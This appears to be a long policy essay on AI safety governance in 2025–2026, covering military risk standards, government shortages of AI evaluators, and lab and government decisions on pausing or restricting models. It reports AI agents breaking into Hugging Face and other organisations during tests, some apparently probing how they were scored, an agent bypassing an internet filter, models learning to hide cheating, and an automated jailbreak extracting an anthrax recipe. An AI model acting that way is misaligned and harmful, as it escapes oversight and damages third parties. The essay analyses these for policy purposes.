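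The thresholds in recent AI laws also look high by military standards. Illinois's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, is far above the point at which MIL-STD-882E starts its top category. But the Illinois threshold determines which dangers a developer must assess, while the military one determines how senior an official must be to accept them. Since MIL-STD-882E lets an official accept any level of risk, Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger case when they appeal to nuclear practice, which does set limits, than when they appeal to military standards in general.

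They are also too quick to dismiss as speculative the danger that a model might act against its developers' wishes. The attack on Hugging Face the year after they wrote supports their demand for safety engineering, since it involved a specific system in a specific setting. But it also shows that the engineers must include the model's own behaviour among the hazards.

Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that technical experts in a democracy should measure risk and let others decide how much to accept. Starr also observed that military organisations tend to put the survival of the regime ahead of the individual. Both points count against letting a state project's generals or scientists make that decision, and against the part of Hastings-Woodhouse's plan that would let a board of technical experts set the acceptable level of risk. Congress could instead set that level by law, and the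 board could decide only whether the evidence showed that a model met it.

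## Do governments have the experts to run frontier AI safely?

A board that decides whether a model is safe enough needs members who can tell strong evidence from weak. Most people with that skill work for the companies that build the models. Britain has hired enough of them to find major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But testing models takes about a hundred specialists, far fewer than the thousands of people each leading company employs to develop them.

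### Building models and judging their risks

People who build frontier models know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, prepare training data and notice early when a training run is going wrong. Risk testers try to get a model to do the most harmful things it can. In one test at Britain's AI Security Institute, four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe.

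Such tests require skill, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. What a model can do depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, so evaluators must experiment to find the set-up that reveals its full ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Governments have some advantages in this testing because their weapons laboratories hold secret knowledge about which steps in making a weapon are hard.

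The skills of testing and training models overlap when the danger comes from training. Christiano, who helped invent a standard training method and then headed safety at the US government's AI testing centre, says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. An evaluator may catch a model cheating, but only someone who understands training can judge whether a new penalty has stopped the cheating or only hidden it. The British institute's researchers can't easily judge this for the leading models because they don't receive information about how companies train them.

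A regulator could do much of its work with good evaluators. A state project would also need people to build the AI, and would have to keep them separate from the evaluators so that nobody assessed their own work.

### Pay, staff and budgets

Pay for most staff at the British institute is capped at £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Someone who turned down $2 million a year would take a pay cut of about 90%. At the extreme, Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were.

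The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration renamed CAISSI in 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
| Top of the ordinary pay scale | About $195,000 | About $195,000 |
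| Publication of test results | Continues, though much stays private | Stopped in June 2026 |

The British budget comes from Mint's *AI oversight* and the staff count from the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the staff numbers. Top pay is nearly the same in both countries, so pay alone can't explain why the British institute is so much larger. It has more money to hire with, and its leaders have been closer to the head of government. Jade Leung, for example, came from OpenAI and advised the prime minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer.

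The gap in funding may grow. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The White House has asked Congress to give CAISI $27 million for 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $84 million on computing roughly every two days.

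CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Christiano has moved to an advisory role and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he helps oversee OpenAI's safety practices.

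The main federal hiring scheme will not fill this gap soon. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one or two years. Fortune (2025) put their salaries at $150,000 to $200,000. By November 2026 the scheme had hired nearly 500 engineers to secure government systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* says the scheme seems more focused on modernising old computer systems than on assessing frontier models.

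The government was also losing experts. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term. At a House hearing covered by PYMNTS, a congressman asked how the government could recruit technologists after firing so many.

### How a shortage of experts makes mistakes more likely

A developer's safety case may rest on dozens of tests that the developer designed and ran. If its engineers used weak scaffolding, the model will look less capable than it is. An official who can't build better scaffolding has no way to discover this, and must either trust the developer or reject the safety case without a good reason.

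In a hypothetical example, companies submit 100 models for approval, and 20 are unsafe. One reviewer judges each model correctly 90% of the time, while another does so 60% of the time, slightly better than tossing a coin.

| Reviewer | Safe, approved | Unsafe, approved | Safe, blocked | Unsafe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 72 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Right 60% of the time | 48 | 8 | 32 | 12 |
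| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker reviewer approves four times as many unsafe models as the better one and also blocks four times as many safe ones. If it were stricter, it would approve fewer unsafe models but block more safe ones. Nearly three-quarters of its refusals are wrong (32 of 44), so companies would have good grounds to complain, and politicians would soon learn to overrule it. They might then overturn the 12 justified refusals too.

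A government can also employ good reviewers and ignore them. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, and CAISI had apparently tested the model at issue days earlier. Transformer reports that CAISI's results had little influence and that the decision resulted from a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president. The block may still have been right, but nobody in the government had to follow the technical evidence or explain why they were setting it aside.

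The experts' position became weaker later that year. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer ties with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, since an adviser close to the president has more influence but may be less willing to give unwelcome advice.

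### Clearances and citizenship

A secret state project could hire only people with security clearances. A new federal employee typically waits two to six months or more for one, and complications such as foreign business ties lengthen the wait. By comparison, the British institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September 2026, about 250 of CISA's prospective employees were waiting for clearance. Agencies can issue interim clearances while an investigation continues, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that they use them unevenly.

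Citizenship rules would exclude many people, because the United States gives full clearances only to its own citizens and grants others limited access in rare cases. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% came from China and 37% from the United States, based on where they earned their first degree. Some have since become citizens, but a project limited to citizens could still lose a large share of its best candidates. Export controls can create the same problem inside a private company, as happened when a June 2026 order restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models.

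People a project turns away may take their skills to a rival. In 1950 the American government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. A state that excluded foreign AI researchers might shorten its lead, and in the race models it needs that lead to be able to act cautiously.

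Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and while Fuchs was born in Germany, Hall was born in New York. Britain lets at least some foreigners do sensitive AI work. An American, Xander Davies, leads the institute's team that tests models' safeguards by attacking them.

### When states did attract the best people

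The Manhattan Project shows that a government can recruit many of a field's leading scientists, including foreigners, when it wants them enough. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942, the year he built the first nuclear reactor. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered the Army to clear Robert Oppenheimer even though its security officers objected to his communist associates. Los Alamos paid its academic scientists roughly what their universities had paid them.

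Scientists joined the Manhattan Project because there was a war on and they feared a German bomb. No company was offering them more money for the same work. An AI researcher today can get rich working on the most advanced models at a company, with more computing power than any government agency could provide. A war, a disaster, or a law that left them nowhere else to do the work might still persuade many to join a state project.

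States have also kept exceptional experts in peacetime, usually in fields where they were the main employer. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics did so independently. Naval Reactors built up its own experts over decades, and neither organization had to compete for staff with companies worth a trillion dollars.

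The British AI institute does have to compete with such companies, so its results are better evidence about the present. Its testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and reported the results so the company could fix the problem. The published safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have passed its findings on privately, so this comparison is stronger evidence of the British team's skill than of any American weakness.

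Even so, the institute's record mostly shows that it can find faults. A safeguard that withstands the institute's attacks may still have holes. The institute has no power to block a model, and its record can't show how well a government would decide when to stop its own.

### Borrowing, paying or taking over the experts

Governments can borrow experts from companies. The Tech Force plans to recruit experienced engineering managers who would take unpaid leave from their employers. The managers expect to keep company shares that vest over several years, though ethics officials may have to review each case for conflicts of interest. This arrangement may be harmless when the managers are replacing an old payroll system, but it would be a serious problem if they were deciding whether their employer's next model was safe, because they could lose money and their old job by rejecting it.

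Selling the shares solves the financial part of the problem but can mean giving up large gains. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he helped found the British institute. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and around $1.5 trillion when it listed. Few people would make that sacrifice if the rules required it. Universities and non-profit organisations can also lend staff, who are less likely to own such shares but may have less experience of frontier models.

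Higher salaries would help too. The Institute for Progress notes that existing law lets federal science agencies pay senior specialists more than the ordinary maximum. These specialists would still earn much less than at a company. Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that higher pay would not be enough, because experts also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. CAISI's treatment of Burns probably hurt recruitment more than an extra $50,000 in pay could have helped it.

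A government that took over an AI company would get its staff as well as its models, but it could not make the staff stay. They would lose the chance to get richer from their shares, and some would refuse military work. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes an employee's resignation after Google signed a Pentagon contract that, by its account, did not restrict the use of Google's AI in killer robots or mass surveillance.

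A hybrid programme could avoid some of these losses by leaving staff employed by their company, as at the contractor-run national laboratories. This would give the state people to build AI, but it would still need its own experts to evaluate it. Scott Kupor, director of the US Office of Personnel Management, has admitted to "a very heavy reliance on contractors and consultants" in remarks published by the agency. Officials who rely on a contractor to explain the risks can't judge whether its work is safe, so they can't use the contract to reward safety.

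### If a laboratory no longer needs its staff

Experts can also make a project safer by refusing to continue. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch argued in June 2026 that a laboratory automated enough to run without its staff would lose the people who object to dangerous work or report it. Today a laboratory depends on hundreds of researchers, any of whom may notice a danger and warn others. If AI systems did the research, the leaders might need only a few loyal people to continue it.

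AI companies' staff do use this influence. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 out of growing concern about the risks. But a developer can usually replace one person who resigns. The former Google DeepMind employee sent a proposal to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, before the Pentagon deal, and Google signed the deal anyway. Staff have much more power if many are ready to leave together, but automation would weaken that threat by making each of them easier to replace.

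The Manhattan Project ignored its dissenters even though it needed its scientists. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and the work continued without him. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly announced surrender terms. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, delayed the petition, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Secrecy kept the signatories from appealing to the public, so scientists' dissent may stop being a check on a state project well before the project automates its research.

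Kirsch's argument also applies to companies, but automation would change more for a government. A state that can't hire enough AI researchers could take a capable model and have it do the research, supervised by a few dozen officials with security clearances. The talent shortage would then no longer stop the state from racing, but the state would still lack people who could check the model's work. If models learn to hide their cheating, as Christiano warns, the officials could not safely rely on the model to check itself.

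## How did AI companies and governments treat safety in 2025 and 2026?

As far as outsiders know, no government has trained a frontier model, so there is no known case of one choosing between making its own model safe and keeping its place in a race. In 2025 and 2026, companies trained the models, and governments bought, restricted and regulated them. Both gave up money, time or military power in some decisions, and those decisions are better evidence of their priorities than their statements are. The evidence is stronger when outsiders can check what was given up, because companies mostly report on themselves and governments keep much of their AI work secret.

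### How competition changed the companies' promises

In 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot for more safety tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid setting off a race. Anthropic later promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards.

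In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development. It promised to publish safety plans and risk reports instead.

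Competition is the best explanation for this change. In the race models, a developer with a short lead takes less care, and Anthropic wrote a similar condition into its policy. Both versions of the policy are public, but no pause under the old pledge is publicly known, so it is hard to say how much the company gave up by dropping it.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days under pressure to release models quickly.

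### Models that broke into real organisations

In the summer of 2026, four developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the admissions. The break-ins happened during tests, most of which were meant to measure how well the models could hack. The developers or their contractors had failed to block internet access from the tests.

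| Developer | What its models did | When it became public | Longest delay | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 21 July | 10 days | Hugging Face had detected the attack |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, starting in April | 30 July | About 4 months | OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | Broke into one company, date unclear | 5 August | Unknown | Unclear |
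| Google | Broke into three companies in May | 18 September | About 4 months | Questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic | Filed 20 incomplete US visa applications, May to August | By mid-October | About 5 months | Unclear |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. Google's model needed less skill, guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two. Meta blamed a set-up mistake in a test by Irregular, a security company.

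Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The visa applications became public later. MeriTalk (2026) attributes the figure of 20 to *The New York Times*.

The companies probably disclosed these break-ins more to protect their reputations than to comply with the law. State laws on AI incidents mostly require reports when somebody is hurt, and these break-ins apparently hurt nobody. OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent once its victim had noticed. Anthropic could have kept quiet about what it found in its logs, so its July disclosure is better evidence of honesty. Google's disclosure is weaker evidence because a newspaper was already asking questions.

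Even the slowest of these disclosures took months, while what happened at Cold War plutonium plants stayed secret for decades. But the table can include only break-ins that somebody noticed or admitted. On 28 September Transluce, a research laboratory, described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. If a secret state project lost control of its agents, the victims might likewise detect an attack but never learn where it came from.

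### What OpenAI stopped

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause seems to have done little harm to its position in the market.

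On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run and within days promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards.

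On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI cancelled a release less than a week after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that companies in a race sometimes stop. But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice, because customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and might delete their files or attack their suppliers. OpenAI might find it harder to hold back a model that customers liked and that was dangerous only to other people.

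Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, but they could not examine the tests or confirm how much training had stopped. Fear of legal action may also have contributed to the pauses. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lawsuit, which OpenAI called unfair, came after the pauses, so it could have influenced them only if OpenAI had expected it.

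### Anthropic's call to slow down

By then, staff were pressing their employers to change. More than 1,300 employees signed the July letter, which required little sacrifice from each of them, but some people gave up their jobs. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because someone less conscientious would replace a company that stopped, while a company that continues may help cause enormous harm. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes him.

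In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three steps: developers would give independent evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

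Anthropic planned to give the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei also wanted them to be free to publish their main findings without the company's edits. If both companies keep this promise, outsiders will be able to check claims they now have to take on trust. But evaluators would still need the companies' permission unless a law gave them a right of access.

The second step needs government help. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint slowdown might count as such an agreement. Amodei therefore suggested the US government could grant exemptions. Exemptions would remove one reason to merge the companies, since separate companies could then agree to wait for one another.

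### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model act as people intend). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff would move from making models more capable to safety and security work.

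Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress in late 2026 equals about twelve weeks of progress in late 2025.

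Aschenbrenner expected that competing companies wouldn't use their leads to work on safety unless they coordinated, but Anthropic used its lead this way on its own. But it paused only one model, and for less time than the few months he thought a safety problem might need. It could also use the chips left idle by the pause to serve customers.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when training will really start. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. In this case, securities law made a safety claim more credible.

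The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's shares, which rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. However, some funds had to buy the shares that day because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at the close. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Investors may have expected the delay to cost Anthropic little, or to help its reputation.

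Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that time. It also wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The 14-day rule addresses the fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can check it, but Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

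Thezvi's objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is more basic. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, and that the company does harm by speeding up the race in order to set an example, when it could set one from second place. Amodei would reply that setting an example works. He says that when job candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, but no rival is known to have matched the six-week delay.

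### The Pentagon's choice of speed

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

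Hegseth's strategy states the choice between speed and safety more plainly than any other government document, and it favours speed. It also carries more weight than a speech because it is an instruction to staff. But Hegseth was writing about how the armed forces use AI. A general who accepts a flawed planning tool might still be careful about training a superintelligence, although nothing in the strategy indicates that a different rule would apply.

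The strategy led to a conflict with Anthropic, which had signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain on 3 March, which let him exclude its products from defence contracts.

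Anthropic and the Pentagon each had a safety argument. Anthropic's limits would have kept an unreliable technology out of decisions to kill, while the Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer some questions from an agency's researchers and Anthropic's objection that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

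The courts have split because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the exclusion under the first law, which covers sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law doesn't require malicious intent, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

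On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The exclusion stands unless the court agrees. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

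Anthropic lost its military contracts and claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in other business, though no court has assessed that figure. The Pentagon lost a model it had already been using on classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described its hurried move to other suppliers. Other public bodies still wanted Anthropic's help. By December, approved public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

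OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain similar limits, which rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But its February agreement cited the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The Pentagon may therefore object less to the limits themselves than to a supplier being able to interpret and enforce them.

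The appeals court treated Anthropic as a risk partly because the company trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates. That is true of every developer, so the reasoning could apply to any company in a hybrid programme. A company that refused to remove a safeguard from a government model could lose all its defence work, not just one contract. The threat would work best against a company that got most of its income from the state, which the state could also control most easily through its fees.

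### When the government stopped a model

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models as a precaution, and the company objected. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received an order under export-control law to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

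Anthropic obeyed but called the order disproportionate. It disputed how serious the jailbreak was and warned that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing frontier models. Its complaint was partly self-interested, since it was losing sales to rivals whose models stayed available. But officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

This episode is the best evidence from the period that a government will give something up to make AI safer. Officials took two of the country's most capable models away from American companies as well as foreign ones. A competitor could not have forced this on Anthropic, and a voluntary promise would not have worked as quickly.

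However, the order was meant to keep Fable and Mythos from foreigners, a narrower purpose than making the models safe. It treated them as dangerous technology, much as a state treats a weapon it intends to keep. Under its terms, Americans could have kept using them with the flaw unfixed. A government might issue such an order and still be careless with a model that only its own staff could use.

Anthropic's own restraint with Mythos may have lasted longer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead of several months. For part of that time, only selected organisations could use it, to find flaws in software. If Amodei's account is accurate, this delay set the company back more than the one he announced in November, but the evidence is again only the company's word.

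### Voluntary promises and a task force

The federal government did not turn its power over Fable into a general rule. An executive order of 2 June had set up National Security Agency tests of new models, but these are voluntary for developers. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. The government gave up nothing by signing.

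Five days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated aim is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The members include Hegseth and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, so any check they put on the race would not be independent of the president, who wants to win it.

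The Force has 120 days to report, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. *The Task Force Is Real* (Thewhiterabbitreport, 2026) says the charter allows an extension. According to Hindustan Times, the Force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking by their models and attempts to bypass safeguards. It will also consider the dangers of too much regulation.

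In October, Clayton said of models that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk reports that he told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its visa applications. If his report leads to compulsory reporting, the government will have fixed a weakness that the summer's disclosures exposed. Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can replace enforceable rules. Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority.

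The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's duties include organising prosecutions over the misuse of AI and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These aims are compatible, since a government can punish fraudsters who use AI and leave developers alone. They suggest that the department worries more about people who misuse AI than about careless developers.

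### What China asks of its developers

China has had binding rules for chatbots since 2023, before any comparable American law. The rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Most of these risks involve political content, discrimination, or commercial and personal rights.

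These rules would do little to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. They also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, and the EU's research exemption similarly leaves out AI still in the laboratory. But the rules are stricter than the Accord, because a company that ignores them can lose the right to operate.

Beijing has used that power against profitable products. New rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable features that let users design humanlike agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The state accepted some loss of business to protect users from emotional harm.

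There is less evidence that China's government is pushing companies to speed up frontier research. A national plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027, which encourages wide adoption more than a race to superintelligence. The same month, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The attempt failed and delayed the model. The government's effort to make China less dependent on American technology therefore slowed a leading developer, and the delay may have left the company less time for safety work.

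China's state media reacted with suspicion to Amodei's September essay, which proposed slowing down. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also rejected the proposal, on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins. Both governments treated it as a threat to their position, while the heads of several competing American companies supported it. However, supporting it committed the executives to little as long as they expected the governments to refuse.

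### What moved them

| Who decided what | What it gave up | Stated reason | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, February 2026 | A safety commitment | Stopping alone would not help | Yes, the policy is public |
| OpenAI paused training, August and September | Two weeks, then an open-ended period | Stronger controls on its agents | Mostly no |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | An October release | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | The release, but not the tests |
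| Anthropic delayed its next model, November | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Partly, through its prospectus |
| The Pentagon adopted its AI strategy, January | Some caution about alignment | Slowness is the greater risk | The text, but few of the effects |
| The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, March | A leading model | Claude might refuse to cooperate | Partly, in court |
| The US government restricted Fable and Mythos, June | Access for foreigners and, in practice, everyone | A jailbreak threatened national security | The order, but not the evidence |
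| The White House and six companies signed the Accord, September | Nothing enforceable | Companies can police themselves | The promises, but not compliance |
| China restricted humanlike AI services, July | Some companies' products | Protection of users | Yes |
| Chinese officials steered DeepSeek to Huawei chips, 2025 | Time on a frontier model | Less dependence on American chips | Only through press reports |

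Competition best explains why Anthropic retreated from its pledge and OpenAI shortened its tests. Liability explains little, because no court had made a developer pay for a model that escaped, and the law's most visible effect was on what Anthropic told its investors. The law could matter more if California wins its lawsuit or Clayton recommends binding rules.

It is hard to tell whether a company acts from conscience or concern for its reputation, because both lead to many of the same actions. One rough test is how it behaves when the public isn't paying attention. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, when few people had heard of the company, and searched its logs for break-ins that no victim had publicly reported. By the time a reporter called Google, the company had known, or could have known, about its model's break-ins for four months. OpenAI's researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra inside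 the company, but the whole industry was under scrutiny by then.

The American and Chinese governments both stopped products when they saw a threat to security or the public, but neither stopped a training run because the model might escape its developers' control. The governments could stop the products easily because somebody else had made them. If the US government had owned Fable in June 2026, the officials who wanted to withdraw it would have had to overrule colleagues whose project depended on it.
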